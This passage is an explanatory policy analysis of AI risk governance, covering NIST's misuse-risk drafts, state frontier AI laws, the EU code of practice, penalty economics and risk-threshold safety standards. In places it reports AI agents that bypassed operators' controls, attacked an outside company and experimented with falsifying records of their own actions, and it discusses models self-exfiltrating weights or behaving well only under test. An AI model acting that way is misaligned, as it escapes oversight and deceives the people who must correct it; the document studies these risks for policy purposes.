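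| Make documents public by default | Developers could share them with the public or selected parties | Developers could also keep them as internal records | No, weaker |

NIST's second draft mostly met one of MIRI's eight requests and partly met two more. On four, it moved further from what MIRI had asked for. NIST also changed who should receive information on risk management. In the first draft, the recipients were to be independent of the developer and able to hold it to account, for instance by making its failings public. In the second, they are mainly other companies in the supply chain, and the stated purpose is to advance the science. NIST kept one recommendation about halting development, which is that developers who learn of an increased risk of unauthorised access to the model should adjust or halt development until they have dealt with that risk.

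Even on uncertainty, NIST's changes were mixed. It added that safeguards are "often underdeveloped and brittle" and that developers should allow for some tests being immature. But it dropped a recommendation, close to MIRI's main argument about evaluations, to account for the possibility that a model's dangerous abilities exceed what a test's substitute tasks can show.

The industry bodies had more success with their comments. NIST now states that the guidance applies to marginal risk, and recommends testing a model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a product. In a new footnote, it asks developers to weigh openness against the danger of exposing sensitive information. SIIA also got a section on eight kinds of actor, from cloud providers to members of the public. It did not get the label it wanted, "aspirational", which NIST had applied to its objectives in the first draft and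 removed in the second. NIST does concede in a footnote that some objectives may be out of reach for now, which makes much the same point.

GovAI got some of what it asked for. NIST added physical security to the plans developers should make, and suggested that developers align their transparency reports with the Seoul commitments and the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. It replaced the practice on risk limits with one that matches expected capabilities to safeguards. This resembles a capability threshold, but developers don't have to say which result would trigger which safeguard. NIST did not adopt safety cases. The second draft also fits METR's request on elicitation. NIST had asked evaluators to test systems that were "reasonably optimized", and now asks them to maximise performance through prompts, software and further training.

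Industry may have done better because NIST gave companies more weight, but industry's requests were also easier to grant. NIST could satisfy the Frontier Model Forum with a few definitions and caveats, whereas MIRI wanted companies to give up some control over their own decisions. Tying a request to a numbered passage didn't guarantee success either, as NIST removed Practice 2.1, to which MIRI had tied its red lines.

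### Why a matching change does not prove influence

A change in the second draft can match an organisation's comment for several reasons other than the organisation's influence. The AI Alliance, which also commented on the first draft, writes that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy says only that several changes were "aligned with" its earlier feedback, which is better wording because it does not claim that the feedback caused them.

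Several organisations may have asked for the same thing. The Frontier Model Forum and SIIA both raised marginal risk, citing a recent report by another Commerce Department agency that recommended it, so NIST might have adopted the idea even if neither had written. MIRI wanted powerful models to stay behind an API, GovAI wanted developers to consider alternatives to open release, and SIIA listed "staged release" among the ways to reduce risk. IAPS's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* asked NIST to reorganise the objectives around a model's life cycle. NIST kept seven objectives but added a diagram linking them to the stages of the life cycle, and the Center for AI Policy also listed more detail on the life cycle among the changes it welcomed. NIST credits feedback from more than 70 experts in its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk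 for Dual-Use Foundation Models* but doesn't say who prompted which change.

The idea may also have been in the first draft. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a way to report incidents of misuse, but Practice 7.3 of the first draft already covered reporting incidents to databases. Someone who compared the comment only with the second draft would wrongly credit the comment. Another possible cause is a government instruction. In October 2024, between the two drafts, the president issued a memorandum directing the AI Safety Institute to publish guidance on testing these models and managing their risks, and the second draft cites it. The memorandum may explain the long new appendices on chemical, biological and cyber risks better than any comment does.

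Some influence also happens in private. GovAI belonged to the AI Safety Institute's consortium, and Schuett sat on its Task Force 5.1, the group SIIA wanted NIST to consult before finishing the guidance. If Schuett changed someone's mind in a meeting, the written comment may have had very little effect.

The best evidence that a comment had influence is a specific change, made where the commenter suggested, that nobody else requested. GovAI's request on physical security comes closest to meeting this standard. NIST added physical security to Practice 2.2, as GovAI had suggested, and MIRI, the Frontier Model Forum and SIIA did not ask for it. But any of the more than 60 other submissions might have included the same request, and GovAI had taken the idea from the G7's code, which NIST's staff could have read. It is therefore only plausible that GovAI's comment caused the change.

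A team that wants an honest record of its influence should list its requests when it files and note which ones the draft already partly meets. When the next version appears, it can mark each request as met, partly met, unmet or weakened, and check who else made it. It can also ask the agency's staff what changed their minds. They may be too polite to say that a comment made no difference, but they can often confirm that it did. An agency may also ignore a request that many commenters share. Jessica Newman, who directed an AI security programme at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, told Miller (2024), in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence*, that NIST had ignored numerous groups that asked it to cover risks to workers in its separate guidance on generative AI.

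### When the government changes

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft appeared. But NIST left the consultation open, and several organisations sent detailed comments in March, including the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) and the Institute for Security and Technology (2025). Biosecurity specialists at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also responded, in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). The Center for AI Policy asked NIST to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it, which would have restored part of the old Practice 2.1.

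NIST appears never to have finished the guidance. As of December 2025, the tracker Digital Policy Alert had recorded nothing after the comment period closed, and in March 2026 NIST's page still carried a call for comments with a deadline that had passed a year earlier. By then the AI Safety Institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose job is to be industry's main point of contact for testing and securing commercial AI. The revocation did not have to end the work, because NIST had also based both drafts on the National AI Initiative Act, which remained law. It is therefore safer for a comment to rely on a statute than on an executive order, though new leaders may still choose not to finish a predecessor's project.

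The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule was more exposed to a change of president. It would have required companies to report to the government every quarter if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or if they had very large computing clusters. They would also have had to answer questions about security and safety test results. MIRI and IAPS both commented. The bureau proposed the rule to carry out Biden's order and had not issued a final version when Trump revoked the order, so it never had to answer the comments. Before spending weeks on a comment, a team can check whether an election is due before the agency is likely to finish.

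Organisations can reuse some of the work from earlier comments. In January 2026 NIST asked for comments on the security of AI agents, systems that plan and act with little or no supervision. *NIST Requesting Industry Input on Security Risks, Safeguards for Agentic AI* (Collins, 2026) lists the topics as threats, technical controls, ways of assessing security, safeguards in use and research priorities. The deadline was 9 March. The request concerned hijacked agents and poisoned training data, among other risks, so a comment on an agent that misbehaves on its own would have had to show why this was also a security problem. GovAI's 2024 comment already contained some suitable text. It recommended that developers monitor an agent's effects on its surroundings as well as what it writes, and that agents identify themselves to the people and software they deal with. NIST had not included either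 recommendation in the monitoring practices of its second misuse draft.

In October 2026 NIST and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act without instruction and bypass their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes steps such as shutting down unwanted behaviour, confirming that agents are contained before they resume work, and notifying the government. The practices include some of what MIRI and the Center for AI Policy had wanted NIST to recommend after misuse, but three later events are each more likely than a 2024 comment to have prompted them. The White House's AI Action Plan called for work on AI incidents in July 2025, NIST held a workshop on them in May 2026, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

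NIST plans to update its main guide to incident response and may add a part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A team could propose its withdrawal procedure again for that update, this time with the wording already drafted. The team might also apply to join NIST's consortium, since members of one of the consortium's task groups gave feedback on the October practices.

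## Advising on bills, laws and codes of practice

A legislature can require what an agency like NIST can only recommend, so the wording of a bill matters more than the wording of guidance. Anyone advising on a bill has to answer five questions about it:

a) Which developers does it cover?

b) What triggers a duty: training a model, using it inside the company, or releasing it?

c) What must the developer disclose, and to whom?

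d) Who checks?

e) What does a breach cost?

Drafters often scatter the answers over several sections, and the definitions can matter as much as the duties.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

On 29 September 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would set up a seven-year programme in the Department of Energy to test the most advanced AI systems.

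| Question | Answer in the bill |
|---|---|
| Who? | Anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" a system trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Trigger? | Being such a developer, which includes taking steps to start a training run; a separate ban applies to release |
| Disclosure? | Code, training data, weights and design details, to the Secretary of Energy, on request |
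| Who checks? | The department, with outside assessors "to the extent feasible" |
| Cost of a breach? | At least $1 million per day, with no upper limit |

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post on MIRI's site that gives its author's own views, is enthusiastic about the bill. The author likes its focus on loss of control and its requirement that the department send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. The department must also develop options for managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The author's main objection is that the bill, as they read it, requires disclosure before release but not before training or internal use, even though a superintelligent system could be dangerous before anyone outside the company had access to it.

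The text is somewhat wider than that, because only the ban on deployment depends on release. Every covered developer must take part in the programme, including one that is starting a training run. The Secretary could therefore ask for the weights of a model that a company uses only internally, and refusing would cost the company at least $1 million a day.

The objection is still partly right, because developers hand over information on request, but the bill doesn't make them tell the department that a training run exists, so officials may not know what to request. A company could also argue that a half-trained model isn't yet a system that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's compute threshold. An adviser could suggest that the senators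 add a similar requirement, with a second notice due before the company first uses the model internally.

A larger gap in the bill is that no test result can block a release, so a developer that gives the department everything it asks for may deploy a model that did terribly in the department's tests. The post acknowledges that the bill would not by itself prevent the premature development of superintelligence, but argues that it would build expertise in government and set a precedent for imposing costs on AI development. Supporting such a mild bill makes sense if the programme's findings lead Congress to act. If they don't, companies could advertise that they had taken part in a federal testing programme, whatever it found.

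The department would hold copies of the most valuable weights in the industry, but the bill sets no security standard for them. The bill also defines a loss-of-control scenario so broadly that it covers any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers", including a chatbot that swears when told not to. That definition does little harm in a programme that collects data, but if Congress later based a licensing system on it, hardly any model would get a licence.

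### MIRI's reply to the Romney framework

In April 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for addressing extreme risks from AI, which focused on people misusing AI to make weapons or attack computer systems. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) welcomed the framework and asked the senators to add loss of control, the risk that a model causes a catastrophe even when its users mean well.

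In the full letter, MIRI pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already listed this risk in their scaling policies and promised to test for it. A senator who had never heard of MIRI could therefore check that the industry took the danger seriously. Advisers can cite scaling policies this way even if they think the policies are worthless as protection.

Treating the model itself as a possible source of danger changes the rest of the framework. A test just before release may then come too late, so MIRI asked for tests during development as well. It wanted security rules to cover a model copying its own weights out of the company, as well as theft by people. It also asked for compulsory outside audits, because companies should not be "grading their own homework".

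MIRI's most technical request was that the regulator be able to change the compute threshold quickly. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. According to research MIRI cited, better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. If that trend held over the programme's seven years, there would be 10.5 halvings, and a model that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need about 7 × 10^22 at the end, roughly 1,400 times less. Under the bill, the department may propose a new definition, but Congress has to approve it by law.

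### How scaling policies became law

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 into law on the day that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill in Congress. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows that the idea came from developers' existing practice. The legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as good practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

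A large developer must now publish a framework covering ten topics, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its security and the risks of using models internally. Most of these topics are parts of a scaling policy. The law also requires the developer to comply with the framework, make no materially false statements about it, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.

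California's law sets no minimum for what a company's scaling policy must contain. A company could set its thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years. It could also remove a promise and justify the change afterwards, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats much of this wording. California asks how a company "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which makes a vague paragraph harder to defend. New York also created an office in its financial regulator to oversee the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that this office can make rules, so it may be able to fill some gaps without new legislation.

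Illinois went furthest in requiring outside checks. The bill that became its law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), requires a yearly independent audit. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. It gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. In Homewood and colleagues' terms, this is a compliance review rather than an adequacy review, so a company that follows a weak framework could still pass.

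The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet these requirements. A company that doesn't sign the code must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
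|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce serious risks; signatories send a framework and model reports to the EU's AI Office | Publish a framework and comply with it; report on each new model | Same, with topics described "in detail" | Same as California |
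| Outside audit | Outside tests of models, with exceptions; no yearly compliance audit | None; the framework must cover the use of third parties | None; same as California | Yearly compliance audit |
| Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule | Same as New York |
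| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Dates | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed Illinois law has the same start dates.

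Advisers can test a legal definition by applying it to a real event, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. California requires a report on a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and on other harm only if it results from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). The attack met neither condition. The only other category that could apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack might qualify because some of the agents experimented with falsifying records of their own actions, but OpenAI's lawyers could dispute both the deception and the increase in risk. New York and Illinois define these incidents in the same way. An adviser who wanted governments to hear about such events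 could ask legislators to add unauthorised attacks on outside systems to the definition, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### What safety organisations won and lost

Safety organisations helped to write California's law, SB 53, whose sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. They had reason to ask for less than before, because Governor Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, the previous year. That bill would have created a state board to oversee developers and required safety protocols before training. Anthropic supported SB 53. Its opponents included the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, while TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

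The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists what the bill lost on its way through the legislature to meet opponents' concerns:

- independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- a maximum penalty of $10 million, cut to $1 million;
- public risk assessments for models used internally, replaced by confidential summaries to a state office;
- the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers;
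- whistleblower protection for contractors;
- some kinds of incident that hadn't caused actual harm.

The sponsors kept the requirements to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents, as well as the protection for employees who report dangers. The loss of public assessments matters most to the organisations in this field, because they can no longer check what a company tells the state about its internal models. California exempts these summaries from its public records law.

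New York's bill shrank in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text has no such ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A requirement for outside auditors had already been removed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

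Illinois then enacted an audit requirement ten months after California had dropped one, and the Illinois requirement starts earlier than California's would have. This supports Hubinger's argument that early laws make better ones easier to pass, though only for one provision. The Illinois legislature passed the bill before the summer's AI break-ins, so the break-ins can't explain it. When one state rejects a provision, it may still be worth a team's time to draft it well for the next state.

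In Europe, some people from these organisations drafted the code of practice themselves. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and invited comments from nearly 1,000 participants. The vice-chairs included GovAI's Anderljung and Marta Ziosi of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Safety organisations wanted compulsory outside testing, and industry groups objected that the AI Act didn't require it. The final code requires it unless a company's model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the company searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none. Signatories need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, so outsiders may see very little.

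MIRI's 2024 letter offers a fair yardstick for the results, although MIRI wrote it for American senators.

| MIRI's request | EU Act and code | California SB 53 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover loss of control | Yes, as one of four risks that every signatory must assess | Yes | Yes |
| Test during development | Yes, at points the company sets | No set tests; the framework must address internal use | Possible if the department asks |
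| Secure weights against the model itself | Yes | Partly; the framework covers "internal or external parties" | No security duty |
| Let the regulator update the compute threshold | Yes, through the Commission | No; a state department only recommends changes | Only if Congress approves |
| Require outside checks | Mostly | No | Yes, by the government |

The EU comes closest to what MIRI asked for, but a "yes" in this table means only that the rule exists. Companies still decide much of how they comply, and the Commission gained the power to fine them only in August 2026.

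### What a fine would cost a large company

For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, California's maximum penalty for one violation would be $1 million, or 0.0025% of revenue. The EU's maximum would be 3%, or $1.2 billion. California would have to prove 1,200 violations to reach that sum. New York or Illinois would have to prove 401, because their maximum is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's minimum of $1 million a day would come to $365 million in a year.

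Suppose that putting proper safeguards in place would delay a release by a month and cost this company a hypothetical $100 million in profit. If fines were all that mattered, a $1 million fine it was sure to pay would not persuade it to delay. Even if California counted the release as three violations, for a missing report, a misleading statement and a breach of the company's framework, the fines would total only $3 million. The EU's maximum fine of $1.2 billion would persuade the company if it thought the chance of paying it was more than about one in twelve.

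This shows that California's fine is too small to outweigh a serious commercial motive by itself. It doesn't show that the EU's fine will deter anyone, because deterrence depends on the fine a company expects rather than the highest one allowed. The Commission has to find a breach, prove that it was intentional or negligent, and set a proportionate amount. Finding the breach may be hardest. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, the dispute was over what one sentence meant. An official would have to resolve disputes like that before fining anyone.

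The comparison also leaves out the other consequences of breaking a law. The Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could easily cost more than the fine. A lawsuit by an attorney general can force a company to hand over internal documents, and its customers and investors will read about it. In California, employees can sue over retaliation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that New York expressly bars private lawsuits over breaches of its act, while California's law has no such provision. Laws also affect arguments inside companies, where a safety team that cites a legal duty will often win an argument it would lose by citing good practice. Nobody has measured this effect for AI laws, and it is probably weakest when a release is worth the most.

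An adviser who wanted larger fines could ask for a percentage of revenue, with a fixed minimum so that a laboratory with no sales would still pay. Clear rules for counting violations would take less political effort. California's law doesn't specify whether breaking the same promise for 100 days is one violation or 100, so the maximum fine could be $1 million or $100 million.

### Federal law and the states

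On 16 September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, 20 organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal "floor" that lets states add stricter rules. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI, the Secure AI Project, Consumer Reports and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that published the letter. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, signed as individuals. METR and GovAI did not sign.

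The signatories ask for government standards, whereas the state laws leave each company to write most of its own rules. They argue that technology companies have shown they can't do so safely. They also want outsiders to evaluate models before companies deploy them internally, the stage that MIRI's author thought the Hawley-Blumenthal bill neglected.

However, the letter does not answer all five questions. It specifies who should set the standards and who should check them, but not which developers to cover or what the penalty for a breach should be. A short letter from such a broad coalition could hardly go further, since Common Cause and the AI safety groups might not agree on a compute threshold. Senate staff would still need someone to supply the missing parts, and a technical governance team is well placed to do so. Thirteen days after the letter, the White House announced its voluntary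 accord, which includes audits but no binding standards.

The letter's third request concerns preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal state laws, so they remain in force unless Congress or a court sets them aside.

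Supporters of preemption argue that companies shouldn't have to follow fifty sets of rules, and that a few states shouldn't decide policy for the whole country on a matter of national security. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe three state laws as an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same laws as "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models everywhere.

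For frontier safety, the second description is more accurate. The three states use the same compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definitions. A company that reports incidents fast enough for New York and Illinois will also meet California's deadlines. Illinois's audits are an extra burden, but one audit a year does not make the laws a patchwork. The argument about who should decide national policy is stronger. California and Illinois have accepted a version of it by barring their cities from regulating frontier developers, presumably because one rule is simpler than many.

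California and New York can let developers meet a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's own, if the federal standard is at least as strict. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it also requires equivalent independent audits. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would similarly treat a developer as having written an adequate safety protocol if it agreed to be bound by the EU's requirements.

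Most of the disagreement therefore concerns what would replace the state laws. A strong federal law that overrode them would give safety organisations much of what they want, while a moratorium without a federal replacement would leave only voluntary promises. A team could propose that a federal law override state rules only on subjects it covers, and only once its own duties are in force. The letter's signatories would probably want states to remain free to set stricter rules, because a federal limit would have stopped Illinois from adding audits to the rules it modelled on California's.

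### Do the rules favour large companies?

Some critics suspect that large AI companies support regulation because it will hurt smaller rivals more than it hurts them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing this strategy by spreading fear. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is consistent with his accusation, but a company that believed its own warnings and already did most of what the law requires would be just as likely to support it.

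The suspicion has some basis. If an audit cost $5 million (an invented figure), that would be 1% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and about 0.01% for one that takes in $40 billion. Large companies can also shape a standard around what they already do, and they have lawyers who know how to deal with regulators.

The usual reply is that the state laws exempt smaller companies from most duties. A developer with revenue below $500 million needs neither a framework nor an audit. If it trains a model above the compute threshold, it must publish a short report with facts such as the release date and intended uses, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. California raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. This is a good answer for these laws, but an audit is still a heavier burden for a company just above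 the revenue threshold than for the largest ones.

The same reply doesn't work for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which has no revenue threshold and covers anyone who substantially modifies a very large model. A start-up that did so could face the same penalty of $1 million a day as OpenAI.

Exempting small companies may leave dangerous models unregulated. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then need to pass another law. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell would already fall outside most of the three state laws, however capable its models were.

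MIRI's 2024 letter gives a reason not to exempt everyone who modifies a model. Further training can quickly and cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, so a small team with a copy of the weights could remove the original developer's protections. Legislators could meet both concerns by making the duty depend on the type of change. Anyone who removes a model's safeguards or substantially increases its dangerous abilities would have to test it and report the results to the government before releasing it. This duty would not apply to someone who adapts a model to summarise medical records.

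## Drafting a safety standard based on acceptable risk

The frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to publish their capability thresholds but let them choose what those thresholds are. Several organisations propose that a standard set the thresholds instead, deriving them from the amount of risk the public will accept. SaferAI has published the most complete design, and researchers at MIRI, GovAI and Apollo Research have written about parts of the problem.

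### From a risk tolerance to a pair of thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the framework behind SaferAI's scorecard. The example below shows how its steps fit together for one misuse risk, in which criminals use a model to break into a large company and cause more than $500 million of damage. The paper sketches a similar case in one sentence with fictional figures, and most of the figures below are also invented.

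The work starts with a risk tolerance, here a chance of less than 1% a year that such an attack succeeds with the model's help. If nobody can quantify the severity, the tolerance can describe the event in words and limit only its probability. Campos and colleagues give the example of a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set these limits through a democratic process. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Until AI has such a regulator, Campos and colleagues want companies to publish their own limits and justify any large departure from what other industries accept.

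A company can also divide its total risk tolerance among different risks. If it wants its next model to be especially good at coding, it can allow more risk from cyberattacks, but it then has to accept less from everything else.

Next, the company models how the harm could come about. Suppose 20 criminal groups try to use the AI model each year. Its full help raises each group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points, and one in 20 break-ins causes more than $500 million of damage. Without safeguards, the model would cause 20 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.1 disasters a year, ten times the tolerance. Figures like these would come partly from tests and partly from a Delphi survey of experts.

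The company then needs measurable signs of danger, called key risk indicators, such as a model's score on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The experts might judge that a model scoring 60% would give criminals the extra 10 points. Other risk indicators track conditions outside the company, such as the number of criminal groups trying. If that number rises from 20 to 40, the risk doubles even though the model hasn't changed. The company also needs key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. This example needs two. The first is the share of groups that get past the model's refusals and filters. The second is the yearly chance that criminals steal the weights, since a theft would give all 20 groups the model's full help.

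The fourth step pairs the thresholds. To get from 0.1 disasters a year to 0.01, the company could allow half of the 1% for each route, which means that at most 5% of groups may get past the filters and the chance of theft may be at most 5%. A more capable model needs better safeguards to stay within the same tolerance:

| Cybench score | Rise in each group's chance | Disasters a year without safeguards | Groups that may get past the filters | Yearly chance of theft allowed |
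|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 points | 0.02 | 25% | 25% |
| 60% | 10 points | 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 30 points | 0.3 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

In the final step, a company that can't reach the required level of safeguards must pause development until it can. For example, a company whose filters let 5% of groups through could not continue with a model that scores 80%. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist for the gravest risks, so in practice a company often has to take its safeguards as given and limit the model's capability instead.

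These thresholds need regular correction. Campos and colleagues ask for open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed. In their example, a model that can read very long documents can help with a biological weapon by using knowledge that a user supplies, even if it learned none of this in training. A risk model that considered only its training would be wrong. After release, the company can compare its forecasts with the attacks that appear in its logs. A named manager should own each risk, and a different senior executive should challenge that manager's decisions.

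### Working with MIRI's number

In its 2024 comment to NIST, MIRI gave a sample threshold under which a deployment should have no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing more than 1,000 people. This threshold applies to each deployment separately, so the total risk grows with the number of deployments. If companies make 20 deployments a year, all exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one such disaster is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2% a year, and about 18% over ten years. A regulator who wanted the whole industry to stay below 1 in 1,000 a year would have to hold each of the 20 deployments to about 1 in 20,000. The regulator would also have to define a deployment, or companies could bundle several updates into one.

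The sample threshold also treats all disasters above 1,000 deaths alike. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people would pass. Dutch guidance on hazardous plants deals with this by making the maximum allowed probability a hundred times lower when the number of deaths is ten times higher. Under that rule, a limit of 1 in 1,000 for 1,000 deaths would become 1 in 100,000 for 10,000 deaths.

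Showing that a model meets the limit is much harder. If the true chance of disaster were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials would be 0.999^n, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. A developer would therefore need about that many trials without a disaster to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single disaster would raise the number needed to about 4,700. Each trial is a deployment, so at 20 a year, reaching 3,000 would take 150 years. The trials also wouldn't be independent, because successive models share flaws and attackers share methods.

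Aviation has the same difficulty, since a direct test of the FAA's limit would take 3 billion flight hours. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate the chance that a dangerous combination of them fails together. The company in the cyber example can do something similar. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of groups get past the filters, it needs only 59 independent attempts by skilled testers, all unsuccessful (0.95^59 is just under 5%). Splitting the risk into steps makes some of them testable, but others, such as how many groups will try and how much damage a break-in does, still depend on judgement.

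### What a safety case can establish

MIRI worries that developers would fill those gaps with "unprincipled arguments" that they are within the limit, and that this would become normal practice. It expects these arguments to be even less valid for misaligned AI than for misuse. For the most severe risks, it therefore asks for an independently assessed affirmative safety case, so that the company has to set out its whole argument and experts can challenge it.

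In the cyber example, the main claim would be that the yearly chance of a $500 million attack is below 1%. Separate claims about the number of attackers, the filters, the security of the weights and the likely damage would support it, each with its own evidence. An assessor might accept the claim about filters but find that the testers had only a week, or that nobody had considered that an employee might sell the weights. METR did this kind of assessment in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about automated research.

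Most safety cases today argue either that the model can't cause a given harm or that safeguards would stop it. The first argument fails once a model is capable enough, and the second is weaker if the model can recognise tests and behave well only during them. A developer would then need evidence that the model won't cause harm even though it could. Campos and colleagues call the methods for producing such evidence assurance processes, and wrote in early 2025 that nobody had demonstrated one that gives strong guarantees for language models. One indicator they suggest is the percentage of a model's internal components that researchers can reverse engineer accurately. Developers may not yet be able to write an adequate safety case for a sufficiently capable model, in which case a rule requiring one would stop its development.

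A good safety case can establish that the risk is acceptable if its assumptions hold and people use the model in the setting it describes, but it can't show that those assumptions are complete. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, adds that current AI safety cases are best guesses, more useful for explaining a developer's reasoning than for guaranteeing anything. Nobody can yet reliably quantify how much confidence a safety case deserves, or write one for models far more advanced than today's.

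Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, still wants companies to build safety cases into their scaling policies. Under "Frontier Safety Policies Plus", a company would write one at several points, perhaps before developing a model further, before using it internally and before releasing it. If the case left too much doubt, the company would strengthen its safeguards. Ideally, it would also commit not to continue until the case showed that the system was safe.

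He also proposes replacing each company's own thresholds with a standard list of precursory capabilities, the skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous. For example, a model can't behave well only in tests unless it can tell tests from real use. Bodies such as NIST or the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would maintain the list, and outsiders could use it to compare companies directly.

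Pistillo raises the main objections to both proposals himself. An ISO standard takes about three years to develop. If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in that time. He suggests that companies first agree on a partial list through the Frontier Model Forum, which would be faster but would let the companies write the first version. This suggestion also doesn't address Barnett and Thiergart's point that nobody has a general method for working out which abilities come first.

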